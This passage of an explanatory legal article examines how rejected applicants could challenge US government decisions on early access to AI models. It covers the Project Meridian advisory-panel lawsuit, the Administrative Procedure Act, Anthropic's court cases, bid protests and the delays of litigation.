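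Three watchdog groups sued the Pentagon on 2 November over Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who both run defence contractors. MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance* reports that the Pentagon allegedly filed no charter and opened no meetings to the public, and that MITRE, which runs federally funded research centres, leads the project. Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight, one of the plaintiffs, told Federal News Network that the Pentagon was trying to present the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service" (*Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee*, 2026).

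If that argument succeeds, an agency could avoid the act by having a research center bring together the outside experts who recommend trusted partners. If it fails, a similar panel for early access would probably need a charter and public records. Judge Amy Berman Jackson had not decided the question by late November. On 23 November she ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records and called its activities "entirely opaque", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The project's report is due on 28 January 2027, so her ruling may come too late to affect the report.

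The act allows closed meetings when members discuss classified matters or trade secrets, as a panel on unreleased models often would. The act would still be useful because the public would know who was on the panel and whether large developers dominated it. But a rejected applicant that won a case under the act would get documents or a better-balanced panel, not access to the model.

### What a rejected applicant can do

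The order gives a rejected applicant no enforceable rights, so any lawsuit has to rest on another law. The most useful is probably the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside an agency's final decision if it is arbitrary or unlawful. It also generally requires an agency to give brief reasons when it denies a written request. An applicant should therefore apply in writing and, if rejected, ask which office made the decision and why.

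A legal challenge may fail depending on who made the choice. If the developer made it, there is no agency decision to challenge, and a private company can generally choose its own customers. If the president made it, the act doesn't apply to him. An applicant has a better chance if it can point to a refusal by a named agency such as the Commerce Department.

The refused organisation then has to show what was wrong with the refusal. Courts usually won't review a choice if the law gives them no standard for judging it, and "trusted partner" has no published definition. If the agency had promised to admit operators that install urgent patches within seven days, and had refused one that takes four, a judge could test the refusal against that promise. Published criteria would make lawsuits easier to win, which may be another reason for officials not to publish any.

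An applicant could also claim that officials unconstitutionally punished it for its speech. Anthropic won on that ground in San Francisco without relying on any right in the June order. But it had public attacks by the president and months of emails as evidence, and it still lost in Washington. A small testing firm might have only a two-line refusal as evidence. It would also find it harder to argue that it deserved a hearing, because it never had access to lose and nobody had publicly called it a danger.

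If the government pays for the work, a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims. A protest could help an evaluator that had bid for a testing contract, but not a hospital that only wanted to use the model.

Time is the biggest obstacle to challenging a selection decision in court. Anthropic filed its case in Washington on 9 March and asked for an emergency order two days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court took four weeks to refuse that order and, even on a fast schedule, 200 days to decide the case. A defender that sued over a 30-day head start would probably be able to buy the model before the court ruled. Even if the defender won, the court would normally send the application back for a new decision instead of granting access, so the main benefit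 would go to whoever applied for the next model.
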